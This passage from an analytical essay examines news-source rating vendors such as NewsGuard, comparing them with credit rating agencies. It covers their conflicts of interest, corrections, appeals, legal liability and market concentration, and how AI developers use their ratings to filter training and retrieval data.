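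The closest American proposal to the Gujarat system was the Franken amendment, section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act. According to the law firm Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the amendment required the SEC to study whether a public or self-regulatory body could assign rating agencies to structured securities, and to set up such a system unless it found a better alternative. The SEC's December 2012 report compared assignment with changes to Rule 17g-5 and other ways of paying agencies, but recommended only a roundtable, according to another law firm, Orrick. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 and never adopted assignment. Duflo and colleagues, who published their results that year, knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

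### Advertisers as customers and investors

Advertisers want to avoid embarrassment, whereas a bond issuer wants high scores. A brand that skips a decent local news site loses almost nothing, because it can reach the same readers elsewhere, but a brand whose advertisement appears beside a health hoax may end up in the news. A vendor that tries to please advertisers is therefore likely to be too harsh on small or controversial outlets. It may also be too lenient with large ones that advertisers need in order to reach enough people.

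NewsGuard is tied to advertising through its investors as well as its customers. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Sues FTC, Claims Omnicom/IPG Condition Unconstitutional* reports that Publicis, one of the world's largest advertising groups, led the investors who backed NewsGuard's launch. In *Media culling*, the German journalist Paul Schreyer (2022) reported that Publicis also organised the recruitment of the other investors, who together put in $6 million. The FTC has since accused Publicis and other agencies, in a lawsuit over advertising standards, of colluding against sites they considered sources of misinformation.

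Schreyer's main objection concerns medicine. Publicis earned more than $1 billion a year from healthcare, and its clients included Pfizer, while NewsGuard was giving low scores to sites that criticised Covid-19 vaccines. NewsGuard replied that investors have no influence on its ratings and no contact with its analysts. Schreyer, whose own magazine NewsGuard was rating at the time, doesn't identify a score that changed because of Publicis. Many of those sites also published false claims about vaccines, which is a simpler explanation for their low scores.

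Still, research on other raters suggests that ownership deserves attention. In *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, Li, Lou and Zhang (2024) found that after Moody's and S&P each bought an ESG rater, those raters gave higher ratings to companies that were already paying clients of their new owners. A similar test of NewsGuard would be difficult because Publicis invested at the start, so there are no earlier scores to compare. Publicis was also an investor and not the owner, so it presumably has less influence.

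Schreyer found closer ties between NewsGuard's staff and the outlets they rated. An analyst who had been an editor at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a leading German newspaper, helped give it 100 points. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, sat on the board of Business Insider, which belongs to the publisher of *Bild*, and *Bild* had a passing score of 69.5. NewsGuard disclosed his seat at the end of *Bild*'s label, and it requires staff to disclose their former employers. *Bild*'s score later fell below 60, so the connection evidently didn't protect it indefinitely. A stricter company would still bar staff from rating their former employers, which seems feasible for one with analysts in several countries.

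Ad Fontes Media also sells to the advertising industry, but its partnership with the marketplace Index Exchange may create a different temptation. A marketplace generally earns more when advertisers buy more space, so it would prefer ratings that leave advertisers plenty of acceptable articles to advertise beside.

### Government contracts, donations and certification fees

NewsGuard received a $750,000 contract from the Pentagon in 2021, according to the Washington Free Beacon. The podcast episode *Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz* asks how a company can judge news coverage of the Defense Department objectively while taking its money, although the host credits NewsGuard for acknowledging the payment. The concern is reasonable even without evidence that the money changed a score. An analyst rating an outlet critical of the military may have to decide whether an official denial counts as evidence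 against a story, and the Pentagon has a stake in that decision.

The contract's potential influence depends on its share of NewsGuard's revenue. At 2% it would have been a minor temptation, but at 20% it would have been well over the SEC's limit for credit rating agencies. NewsGuard doesn't disclose its clients, so outsiders can't work out the share.

Small donors can't pressure Media Bias/Fact Check individually, but they may share a political outlook and stop giving if it upgrades an outlet they dislike. The site also earns more from advertising when it gets more traffic, and ratings of famous or hated outlets probably attract more visitors than ratings of obscure local papers. This incentive is more likely to affect which outlets it reviews, and how often, than the scores it gives them.

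The Global Disinformation Index is a non-profit that depends on funders who want to reduce disinformation. If those funders judge its success by how much disinformation it finds, strict ratings help its next funding application, and it could lose its funding by finding too little. Credit rating agencies have the opposite incentive, because they lose customers when they find too much risk.

Certification is the part of the market most like credit rating before 2008. Outlets hire their own audit firms and must renew a Journalism Trust Initiative certificate every two years, so the firms can hope for repeat business. An outlet can also keep its answers private if they would look bad, a form of the selective disclosure that Skreta and Veldkamp describe.

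AllSides charges upfront for its balance audit, much like the arrangement Cuomo negotiated, so it doesn't lose the fee by failing an outlet. But few outlets would apply to a certifier that fails almost everyone, so AllSides still has some reason to be generous.

The Gujarat reforms would suit the Journalism Trust Initiative well. It could collect the audit fees in a common fund, assign audit firms at random and have another firm repeat some of the audits. Most of what the auditors check, such as whether an outlet has a complaints procedure or names its owner, is concrete enough for a second auditor to confirm. The reforms would help less with NewsGuard's verdicts on false content, because those depend more on judgment and outlets don't pay for them.

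### NewsGuard as tester, supplier and competitor

NewsGuard has tested leading chatbots regularly since 2023. It says the top 11 repeat false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time on average. On its sales page for AI companies, NewsGuard puts the failure rate at "up to 40+%" and offers its data and testing as the remedy. Since June 2026 it has also had its own chatbot, which it advertises with the 35% figure.

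Issuers rewarded credit rating agencies for good grades, but NewsGuard benefits when chatbots do badly. The companies it tests are potential customers for its data and, since June, competitors of its own chatbot. A worse result gives them more reason to buy the data and makes NewsGuard's chatbot look better. These conflicts don't make the results false, but NewsGuard chooses the questions and decides which answers count as failures.

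NewsGuard says the 35% figure measures how often chatbots spread claims its staff have debunked on controversial topics, so it doesn't mean that a third of answers to ordinary news questions are false. Someone who asks a chatbot about an election result or a new tax is much less likely to get a false answer than someone who asks about a rumour from a Russian influence operation.

A test of this kind would probably overstate how well NewsGuard's chatbot performs, because the chatbot checks its answers against the company's own catalogue of debunked claims. A fairer test would use false claims collected by an independent group and kept secret from all the companies. It would also include ordinary questions, to show whether a chatbot avoids falsehoods only by refusing to say much.

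NewsGuard blames the failures partly on AI models that "indiscriminately train on" an internet full of disinformation. In DeVerna and colleagues' study, most of the sites that OpenAI's search models cited had high NewsGuard ratings, which gives some reason to doubt that current products are so indiscriminate when they search. But this finding concerns search, not training, and the study used claims that PolitiFact had already checked, which are easier to handle than a fresh rumour. Chatbots can have a real problem with false claims even if NewsGuard's figures exaggerate how often users encounter it.

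The new chatbot also gives NewsGuard a financial connection to the outlets it rates. NewsGuard charges $6 a month for the chatbot and says it will share revenue equally with the publishers whose work it cites. Some publishers will promote the chatbot to their readers, and selected ones will get half the subscription revenue they bring in. The partners include *The Atlantic*, the libertarian magazine *Reason* and the fact-checking site Snopes.

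Suppose a partner brings in 10,000 subscribers, each paying about $4 a month after the advertised 33% discount. The partner and NewsGuard would each get about $20,000 a month, before any other payments to publishers. If NewsGuard then lowered the partner's score from 65 to 55, it would have to remove the partner from the chatbot's sources and would probably lose the partner's help in finding subscribers. Outlets still don't pay for their ratings, but NewsGuard can now lose money by lowering a partner's score.

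NewsGuard has some protection against this. It excludes any outlet that scores below 60, promotes provably false claims or belongs to a hostile foreign operation, so it shouldn't be able to keep a partner that fails badly without breaking its own published rules. It also says that all cited publishers will get a share of the revenue, including those that don't promote the chatbot. Its argument that sharing revenue aligns the interests of readers and publishers may be true of paying for good journalism, but it doesn't address NewsGuard's own interest in keeping its partners.

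Outsiders can at least check for favouritism, because NewsGuard had rated many of these outlets before they became partners. Researchers could compare changes in partners' scores after June 2026 with changes in the scores of similar outlets that didn't join, as Li and colleagues did with the ESG raters. NewsGuard could make this easier by publishing a complete list of partners and the dates they joined.

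### What AI developers might want from a vendor

AI developers could influence a rating company mainly by choosing which ratings to pay for. If all they continue to license from NewsGuard is its data on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, the company has a reason to move analysts towards foreign propaganda and review American outlets less often. Customers could therefore change what the ratings cover even if every score is honest.

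A developer that did buy the full ratings might want high scores for publishers whose articles it has paid to use, lenient scores for large sites that supply a lot of training text, and scores that don't anger whichever party is in power. Egan-Jones's record suggests that a rater can drift towards what its subscribers want without anyone outside noticing at the time.

The risk would be greatest if a developer paid for a private list made to its own specifications. Outlets wouldn't know they were on it and so couldn't complain, and researchers couldn't compare it with the public scores. This is close to the SEC's worry about Egan-Jones's private ratings, except that an insurer's regulator can ask to see those.

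## Errors in ratings: correction, appeal and liability

Even a vendor with no conflict of interest makes mistakes. It may get a fact wrong, such as calling a true story false. It may get the facts right but misapply one of its own criteria, or fail to update a score after the outlet changes. A developer can also misuse a sound score, say by reading it as the probability that any given article is true. The vendor can't fix that misuse, because its database contains nothing to correct.

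Some outdated scores are unavoidable. NewsGuard's reviews are about eight months apart on average, so an outlet that reforms midway between two reviews waits about four months for the next one. It can ask for an early review, but an outlet that has gotten worse has no reason to.

### How long a mistake lasts in a model

A hypothetical local newspaper, the *Harbour Gazette*, would score 87.5 under NewsGuard's system because it rarely publishes corrections. If an analyst confused it with a similarly named hoax site and failed it on false content and responsible reporting, it would lose the 40 points those two criteria carry, and its score would drop to 47.5.

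| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The vendor publishes the wrong score |
| 2 March | A chatbot's search system, which updates daily, stops retrieving the *Gazette* |
| 15 March | The chatbot's developer uses a copy of the scores to filter pretraining text for its next model, and drops every page from the *Gazette* |
| 20 May | During fine-tuning, graders mark down answers that rely on the *Gazette* |
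| 10 June | The *Gazette* finds out and complains |
| 11 June | The vendor corrects the score |
| 12 June | The search system starts retrieving the *Gazette* again |
| 1 September | The developer releases the new model |

The vendor corrects its database within a day of the complaint, and the search system picks up the correction a day later. But the new model, released almost three months after the correction, still reflects the mistake, and will until the developer retrains or replaces it.

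Losing one small newspaper would hardly change a model's general knowledge. The model would mainly miss stories that nobody else covered, such as a council's decision to close a clinic. The developer could train the model further on the missing pages only if it knew they were missing, but this would cost much less than starting again. The effect of fine-tuning would be harder to notice. Even if the search system fetched a *Gazette* article in September, the model might still prefer a worse source.

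A score that is too high lets falsehoods into the training text. The developer can add accurate text later, but can't simply delete what the model learned from one site.

### Mistakes NewsGuard has corrected

NewsGuard's best-known errors concern the origin of Covid-19. Early in the pandemic, some of its labels used the term "conspiracy theory" for the idea that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. In June 2021, after several scientists and President Biden had begun to treat a leak as plausible, NewsGuard corrected 21 labels and apologised. It said it had misdescribed what some sites claimed, or had grouped the unproven claim of a leak with the claim that the virus was man-made, which it considered false.

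*Who Fact Checks the Fact Checkers?*, by Magness and Yang, quotes the statement containing the apology. The report was written for the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank that NewsGuard was reviewing at the time. AIER is not a neutral source, but the podcast page for *Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz* quotes the same apology from NewsGuard's website.

The two sides disagree about whether the errors lowered any scores. Magness and Yang say that NewsGuard penalised sites for raising the possibility of a leak. Crovitz (2024) says in *NewsGuard Statement* that the company never gave a site a lower score for publishing the theory and "always found" it credible. The claim about scores could be true, since a site that promoted the theory may have failed because of other falsehoods. Magness and Yang concede that one of the sites they mention, an alternative-medicine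 blog, made other fringe claims. But NewsGuard apologised for calling the leak a conspiracy theory, which it would not have needed to do if it had always found the theory credible.

NewsGuard could have settled the question by publishing the 21 labels with their scores before and after the correction. According to Magness and Yang, it didn't respond when AIER asked for the list.

AIER also caught a simpler mistake. NewsGuard had written that none of the three people who wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 statement against lockdowns, had previously published peer-reviewed research on Covid-19. One of them, Jay Bhattacharya, had co-written a study published in a leading medical journal in May 2020. NewsGuard's health editor, John Gregory, conceded that the claim needed correcting. This claim was easy to check, whereas the lab-leak labels involved a judgment about how to describe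 an open question.

NewsGuard has sometimes reversed a whole rating. Nieman Lab reported that it rated the Mail Online, the website of Britain's *Daily Mail*, as unreliable, then reversed the rating and said "We made a mistake". The site is large enough to get a rater's attention, but a small outlet with an equally good case might have waited longer.

NewsGuard's dispute with the Washington Free Beacon in 2026 ended less clearly. NewsGuard wrote in its label that the outlet "has occasionally published false or egregiously misleading information", and gave one example, an August 2024 article about Vot-ER, a non-profit that helps doctors register patients to vote. The article said Vot-ER had worked with Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical-records software, to put questions about voter registration into patients' charts. NewsGuard called this false and traced it to an April Fools' joke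 by Epic. It also quoted an Epic spokesman as saying the software did not collect voter registration information.

The Washington Free Beacon then cited a page from Vot-ER's parent organisation that described voter registration as "seamlessly integrated" into the summary patients receive after a visit. It also found an advertisement for a workshop led by an "Epic expert" who had built voter registration tools. NewsGuard's Skibinski removed the example but did not accept that NewsGuard had made a factual error. He said he had seen no evidence that Epic had added a feature for recording patients' voter status, which the article seemed to imply.

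The web pages don't settle exactly what Epic's software recorded, but they suggest that some form of integration existed, so NewsGuard had too little basis for calling the article false. The Free Beacon's score stayed at 80 because the site had passed the criterion on false content despite the example. A developer that licensed only the scores would have seen no change, but one that also gave a model the label's text could have led it to repeat the accusation.

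### Comment, complaint and appeal

If an outlet's comments before publication don't persuade NewsGuard, the outlet can send a longer complaint, which the company publishes on its website and links to from the label. According to NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings*, the company updates a rating immediately when it learns of an error, and publishers can ask for a new review once they have changed their practices.

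NewsGuard publishes hostile complaints. Selvig (2022), in *Mercola.com*, wrote on behalf of an American health site that NewsGuard's health editor was a politically biased "lab leak denialist" and that the advertising group Publicis owned the company. Publicis is an investor. NewsGuard printed the letter with its own reply so that readers can compare the two, which is more than most news outlets offer the people they criticise.

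NewsGuard's published process includes no appeal to anyone outside the company. Its two chief executives review every label before publication, so an outlet that complains is asking the company to overrule its own leaders. Media Bias/Fact Check has a similar problem because its founder makes the final decision on ratings.

Consortium News, the left-leaning website that later sued NewsGuard, had reason to doubt that NewsGuard would take its answers seriously. *Consortium News’ Suit Against NewsGuard & the USG* (Lauria, 2025) gives the site's side. NewsGuard's first email, in March 2022, asked about the site's "publication of false content". When the site objected, the reviewer apologised for the wording and said they had not reached a conclusion. Consortium News then sent a 7,500-word defence of its reporting on Ukraine, but NewsGuard still failed it for false content that August. The reviewer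 may have considered the defence and found it unconvincing. A second analyst who hadn't worked on the draft could have given the outlet more reason to believe that its defence had been considered.

Credit rating agencies in the European Union must give an issuer at least a full working day before publication to point out factual errors. NewsGuard voluntarily requests comment for the same purpose. Neither arrangement gives the rated party a say in the final judgment, and probably neither should, because a rater that needed its subjects' consent would be useless.

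Vendors could do more to publicise corrections. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, promises in its *Corrections policy* to make a correction prominent, for instance in the headline, if the error changes a verdict. NewsGuard notes changes at the bottom of the label, where a reader can find them, but software that imports scores doesn't read these notes. AI developers need a separate list of the scores that were wrong, with the date each error began and the reason for it. Without one, a developer that trained a model in March can't tell whether an outlet whose score rose in June had improved or had deserved the higher score all along. The developer needs to repair the model only in the second case.

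### Why rated parties usually lose in court

An outlet that can't persuade a vendor to change a rating can sue for defamation, broadly a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, it then has to overcome the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a statement on a matter of public concern must be provably false before a media defendant can be liable. Calling a statement an opinion isn't enough to protect it. For example, "In my opinion, Jones is a liar" still implies that Jones told a lie, which evidence could disprove.

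A Colorado school district tested this rule by suing Moody's. In October 1993, the district refinanced some of its debt and hired two other agencies to rate the new bonds. Less than two hours after sales opened, Moody's published an article that called the outlook for the district's debt "negative". Orders stopped, some buyers cancelled, and the district had to offer a higher interest rate. The district estimated its loss at $769,000 and accused Moody's of punishing it for hiring competitors.

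The appeal court ruled for Moody's without deciding whether the accusation was true. Judge Henry (1999), in *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc*, reasoned that creditworthiness depends on many factors, which two evaluators could weigh differently, so a "negative outlook" was too vague to prove false. The district had not disputed the specific facts Moody's gave, which were a state funding shortfall and a constitutional limit on taxes. If Moody's had invented a missed debt payment, the district would have had a much better case.

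The First Amendment can protect a rating agency even when the customer that paid for the rating sues. Orange County in California, which went bankrupt in 1994, sued S&P for more than $2 billion over ratings of the county's own debt. The court treated the ratings as speech on a matter of public concern, according to FindLaw's *Independent Role of Rating Agencies Affirmed*. The county therefore had to prove "actual malice", meaning that S&P knew the ratings were false or recklessly ignored whether they were. It settled in 1999 for $140,000.

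Consortium News also lost its suit against NewsGuard. Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed it in March 2025 and, by Lauria's account, ruled that the site hadn't established that NewsGuard made false statements about it. She rejected a separate claim that tried to hold the government responsible for the ratings. Consortium News then paid $65,000 towards NewsGuard's legal fees, a serious cost for a small publisher and one that may discourage others from suing.

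Lauria's strongest complaint is about sampling. NewsGuard based its verdict on six of about 25,000 articles, yet its warning appeared beside everything the site had published since 1995. He calculates a margin of error of 40 percentage points, which is roughly right for a random sample of six, but NewsGuard didn't pick the articles at random or try to estimate the share that were false. A developer that uses the score to exclude the whole archive needs to know how often the site publishes falsehoods, and six bad articles can only show that it has published some on an important subject.

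A vendor's label contains specific claims about an outlet, which a court could find true or false. Under these cases, the score looks much more like protected opinion, because it combines those claims with judgments about their importance. Developers are most likely to import the score, so the part of a rating with the most influence on a model is also the hardest to challenge in court.

A vendor may have less legal protection when it circulates its ratings privately. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit-reporting company had wrongly told five subscribers that a Vermont builder had filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court let the builder keep $350,000 in damages without proving actual malice, partly because so few people had seen the report. A trust data vendor might face similar liability if it put a false statement about an outlet in a confidential list for one AI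 developer, but the outlet would first have to discover that the list existed.

### Investors who relied on the ratings

Investors have had somewhat more success than rated parties, mainly when the ratings weren't public. In 2009, a federal court in New York allowed Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and other investors to sue Moody's and S&P for fraud. The investors had bought notes from Cheyne, a structured investment vehicle (a fund that sells short-term debt to buy longer-term assets such as mortgage securities). According to Crowell & Moring's *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings* (2009), the agencies had helped to structure the notes they rated. The court held that the agencies lost their usual First Amendment protection because they had given the ratings to a "select group of investors" and not to the public.

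The Abu Dhabi case was unusual because it got past the preliminary stage. Reuters, as quoted by the investors' law firm Robbins Geller, counted more than three dozen other suits over mortgage-backed securities in which investors did not get that far against the agencies. The parties in the Abu Dhabi case settled, so no jury decided whether the agencies had committed fraud.

The California state pension fund, CalPERS, brought a similar claim for negligence. It had invested $1.3 billion in Cheyne and two other SIVs, all with top ratings, and lost perhaps $1 billion. The agencies pointed out that they had warned that ratings were subjective views and that investors should do their own research. CalPERS answered that investors couldn't check the SIVs' exact holdings because these were confidential. In *California Public Employees’ Retirement System v. Moody’s Investors Service, Inc* (2014), the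 California Court of Appeal accepted that the suit concerned speech but let it continue because CalPERS had shown it would probably win. The ruling didn't establish that the agencies had been negligent, but FOW's *CalPERS nets $130m as Moody’s settles mortgage case* calls it a landmark because it allowed negligence claims over ratings of privately placed securities.

CalPERS did not know about the ratings when its agents bought the notes, much as a chatbot's user doesn't know which ratings a developer applied. But the agents were investing CalPERS's money on its behalf. A chatbot user who lost money after a bad answer would have to show that the vendor owed a duty to someone it had no dealings with, and that the rating caused the answer. Pretraining leaves no record that could prove that connection. The developer is a more obvious defendant, because it chose the vendor, decided how to use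 the scores and sold the product.

An Australian court went further than the American ones and ruled against a rating agency after a full trial. In 2006, S&P gave its AAA rating to complex notes created by the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and local councils in New South Wales lost about 90% of what they invested in them. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services* (2012), Justice Jayne Jagot found the rating misleading and negligent. She reasoned that the rating expressed S&P's opinion and also implied that S&P had reasonable grounds for it and had taken reasonable care. But S&P had accepted an important figure for market volatility from the bank without calculating it independently. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2014.

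Jagot's reasoning fits source ratings better than a debate about whether a score is a fact or an opinion. A court can ask whether the analyst read the articles, checked the evidence and followed the published criteria, and it doesn't need to decide how reliable the outlet is. An analyst who rated the *Harbour Gazette* after reading the wrong website would fail that test, whatever the newspaper's quality.

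### Settlements and tougher liability

The largest payments went to governments. S&P agreed in February 2015 to pay $1.5 billion to resolve claims by the US Justice Department, more than a dozen states and CalPERS, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *S&P Said to Settle CalPERS Ratings Lawsuit for $125 Million*. The ratings dated from 2004 to 2007. Kell (2015) reported that S&P said it settled to avoid the "delay, uncertainty, inconvenience, and expense" of more litigation. Moody's settled with CalPERS for $130 million in 2016, bringing the fund's total from the two companies to $255 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CalPERS settles with Moody’s for $130 million in ratings case* (2016). In January 2017, Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million to the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia.

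The Justice Department accused S&P of lying about how it formed its opinions, by promising independent and objective ratings while adjusting them to win business. The case did not depend on proving that an opinion was false. A vendor that calls its ratings "apolitical" or says that two editors check every label is making a similar promise, which a customer could test against internal emails. The money arrived eight to thirteen years after the ratings, so although it may have punished the agencies, it came far too late to correct anything.

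Congress tried to increase the threat of lawsuits against rating agencies through the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. One provision made it easier for investors to begin a fraud case by requiring only facts that strongly suggested an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security or to verify facts independently. Another removed an exemption that had protected agencies from liability as experts when their ratings appeared in the documents used to sell securities. An expert may have to compensate investors for a misleading statement in those documents, even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone, unless it can show that it investigated properly.

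The agencies responded by refusing the consent that issuers now needed to include ratings in the documents. SEC rules still required the documents to disclose the ratings, so the public market for new asset-backed securities froze. On July 22, the day after the act became law, the SEC told Ford's finance arm that it would not take action if Ford left the ratings out. The relief was to last six months, but the SEC extended it indefinitely in November. Investors still needed the ratings and kept using them, while the agencies avoided the new liability.

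The remaining changes may have made ratings worse. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act and found that they became lower on average but no more accurate. Agencies gave more false warnings, meaning low grades to bonds that didn't default within a year, and bond and share prices reacted less to downgrades. Agencies probably rated pessimistically to protect themselves, since investors rarely sue over a rating that was too low.

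The study is a limited guide to liability because Dodd-Frank also increased regulation of the agencies, so the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of the threat of lawsuits. They also studied corporate bonds, which had caused much less trouble than mortgage securities. But source raters could plausibly rate defensively too, which would make their ratings less useful to developers who want to know which sources are accurate. A vendor would mark down every doubtful outlet if only users could sue, and if only outlets could, it would give generous scores to publishers with good lawyers or stop rating them.

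Article 35a of the European Union's regulation on credit rating agencies, added in 2013, lets investors and issuers claim damages if an agency breaks specified rules intentionally or through gross negligence and the breach affects a rating. An investor must have reasonably relied on the rating, and an issuer can't claim if its own misleading information caused the breach. Claimants must give detailed evidence of the breach, though courts must take into account that the agency holds much of it. National law defines gross negligence.

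Article 35a has the advantage of tying liability to breaches of conduct rules, such as those on conflicts of interest, rather than to honest mistakes of judgment. It protects both investors and rated parties, so an agency can't avoid liability just by rating harshly. However, gross negligence is hard for outsiders to prove, and successful claims are rare. Vendors are not subject to a comparable set of legal rules to which liability could be tied.

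### A right to dispute a rating

Americans have a quicker remedy against credit bureaus, a different kind of rater. These bureaus keep files on individuals' loans and payments, which lenders use to decide whom to lend to. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and later amendments, a lender that turns someone down because of a report must say so and name the bureau. The person can then see the file and dispute anything in it. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete information that is wrong or that it can't verify. If the person still disagrees, they can add a short statement to the file. They can also ask the bureau to notify anyone who received the report in the previous six months, or two years for employers.

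The act combines these rights with considerable protection for bureaus against defamation claims over what they report, unless they act with malice. Bureaus can still be liable for failing to follow the procedures. For source ratings, this arrangement seems better than more defamation suits, because an honest outlet gets a correction within weeks and no judge has to decide how trustworthy the outlet is.

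It would also catch real errors. In its *Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003* (2012), the FTC had about 1,000 people check their files with expert help. After a dispute, a bureau changed at least one report for about a fifth of them, and for about 5% the change moved them to a better category of credit risk. Most of these people would presumably never have found the mistakes without checking their files.

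The act covers individual consumers, so it gives a news company no rights over its source rating. NewsGuard voluntarily offers some of the same things, including a written explanation and a place for the outlet's reply. But it doesn't promise a decision within a fixed time, and an outlet can't find out who used its score.

Under an equivalent for rated outlets, a developer that excluded an outlet because of a rating would first give it that missing notice, naming the vendor that supplied the rating. The vendor would show the outlet the articles and evidence behind each failed criterion, and have someone who hadn't worked on the rating answer any dispute within 30 days. It would have to remove any factual claim it couldn't support. On matters of judgment, such as whether six false articles are too many, it would only have to explain its decision and attach the outlet's reply.

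The vendor would also send corrections to every customer that had received the wrong score. In the *Harbour Gazette* case, a six-month limit would be long enough to reach the developer that copied the scores in March. The developer would need its own record of which version of the scores it used for each model. It could then restore the newspaper in retrieval at once, consider some extra training if the missing text was important, and use the corrected score when it trains its next model. Requiring it to retrain a whole model would be unreasonable for one local newspaper, but reasonable if a vendor had misjudged several hundred outlets in the same way.

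Propaganda outlets would try to abuse the dispute process by filing endless complaints. Credit bureaus face the same problem and are allowed to reject frivolous disputes. NewsGuard has rated 12,765 websites, while the bureaus hold files on some 200 million Americans, so the cost of handling disputes should be manageable. But the bureaus have often just asked the lender that supplied the disputed information whether it was right, and accepted the answer. A rating vendor would repeat that mistake if it sent each complaint back to the original analyst.

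Giving a chatbot's user a similar right is harder, because a borrower has one file with a limited number of entries, while a model's answer may depend on text from millions of sites. For retrieval, the developer could show which pages the model used, which vendor's ratings it applied, and whether it removed relevant pages because of a low score. The user could ask for the answer again without the filter, or report a source that seemed misrated. For pretraining, the developer could disclose which version of the ratings it used and which outlets it dropped, but it couldn't say how an answer would have differed without the filtering. The user's most practical remedy would be to report a specific false answer, which the developer could correct without first working out which rating, if any, caused the error.

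## Few raters and copied judgments

A developer that doubts one vendor's score can look for a second opinion, but this helps only if another vendor has rated the same outlet and has not made the same mistake. Congress passed the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act in 2006 to give investors more opinions. Since then, new agencies have struggled to win business, and more competition has not always produced better ratings.

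### Why three agencies still dominate credit rating

At the end of 2023, S&P accounted for 49.96% of all outstanding ratings by registered agencies, Moody's for 31.73% and Fitch for 12.46%, according to the SEC (2025). Their combined share was 94.15%, down from 98.8% in 2007, and they earned 91.9% of the industry's revenue. Seven smaller agencies shared the rest.

More than three-quarters of these ratings are for government securities, where the large agencies are strongest. The three have 78.6% of the remaining ratings. Smaller agencies have done well with securities backed by pools of loans. In 2023, DBRS rated 88% of new US student-loan securities by value, and KBRA rated 63% of privately issued securities backed by commercial mortgages.

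The market for corporate bond ratings has changed much less. Sibthorpe, in *Finishing What Congress Started*, counted 5,588 investment-grade bonds from US companies outside finance and utilities at the end of 2024. Moody's had rated 98.6% of them and S&P 94.3%, since most bonds have more than one rating. Sibthorpe argues that a bank can easily hire a different agency for each new pool of loans, whereas a company that drops S&P may lose many of its investors. His explanation is convincing, even though he works for DBRS, which would gain from weaker rivals.

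The contracts that tell fund managers what they may buy often name the large agencies. Some bond indices also accept only bonds that particular agencies have rated, and index funds buy what is in the index. Index funds' share of the assets in long-term US funds grew from 21% in 2011 to 43% in 2021, so the index rules now matter more. According to Sibthorpe, S&P owns one family of indices, iBoxx, that recognises only the three large agencies. Companies therefore pay for the ratings that investors require, and because most bonds then have those ratings, investors keep requiring them. A newcomer can't easily enter this market just by being more accurate.

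The SEC acknowledges that the costs of its rules under the Dodd-Frank Act may also keep out competitors. The rule limiting each client to 10% of an agency's revenue is sensible, but it can affect small agencies more. S&P had ratings revenue of $3.3 billion in 2023, so one client would have to pay it about $330 million to reach the limit. An agency with revenue of $20 million would reach it at $2 million. The SEC gave KBRA a temporary exemption from this rule but refused one to Egan-Jones.

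### When competition makes ratings worse

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings as Fitch grew into a serious rival. The two older agencies' ratings also became worse at predicting default and less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. This timing doesn't prove that Fitch's growth caused the changes, but there is a good reason why it might have.

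In an earlier draft, *Reputation and competition* (2009), Becker and Milbourn argued that an agency protects its reputation partly because it expects that reputation to earn money later. Competition reduces those future earnings. In the earlier example, an agency with $10 million of future profit at stake would refuse any fee below $2 million for a false rating. If a new rival cuts that profit to $5 million, the agency would accept a fee of just over $1 million. Competition may also push fees down, which reduces the temptation, but an issuer that can choose between agencies will still prefer the lenient one.

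Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a warning that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality". In those sectors, the work goes to whichever agency demands the smallest cushion against losses before giving the top rating. An agency that improved its model and asked for a larger cushion would lose the work.

Sibthorpe replies that smaller agencies' success with loan-backed securities shows that competition and quality can coexist. His figures show that these agencies won business, but not that their ratings were accurate. Agencies also matched each other's generous ratings on loan-backed securities before 2008. He argues more convincingly that relying on two firms concentrates the risk of a bad method. Adding agencies can reduce that risk, but it can also make each agency more lenient if issuers choose which ones to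 hire.

Most outlets can't choose their source rater, so competition between vendors should do less harm than it does among credit rating agencies. A new vendor would have to win over advertisers or AI developers, which gives it a reason to be accurate if those customers want accuracy. Certification is an exception, because if more audit firms competed for Journalism Trust Initiative work, outlets could more easily hire a lenient one.

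### NewsGuard's small sales and wide influence

NewsGuard told the FTC that it has less than 0.1% of the market for brand-safety tools, which help advertisers avoid embarrassing websites. It was arguing that it couldn't be a legitimate target for an antitrust investigation of that market, so it had an interest in defining the market broadly. Many of these tools look for content such as violence or pornography and don't judge journalism. NewsGuard's share of spending on source ratings must be much larger, though no public figures show how large.

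Even an accurate share of sales would miss much of a vendor's influence, because people can copy a rating many times after one sale, or without any sale. In Lin and colleagues' comparison of 11,520 websites, NewsGuard supplied ratings for 71% of the sites, Media Bias/Fact Check for 28%, and Ad Fontes for 2%.

Researchers rely heavily on NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, the two vendors with the widest coverage. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, call them "operational gold standards" that researchers, platforms and policymakers widely use. According to Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, earlier researchers trained software to judge websites by using a rating service's published values as the right answers. Such software learns the service's mistakes along with its good judgments, and people who use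 the software may not know where either came from.

Copying can also make a check look more independent than it is. Lin and colleagues' combined score leaves out NewsGuard, so other researchers use the score to confirm results based on NewsGuard's ratings. But three of the five sets of ratings behind the score draw on Media Bias/Fact Check, so a mistake by this small organisation could enter the score three times.

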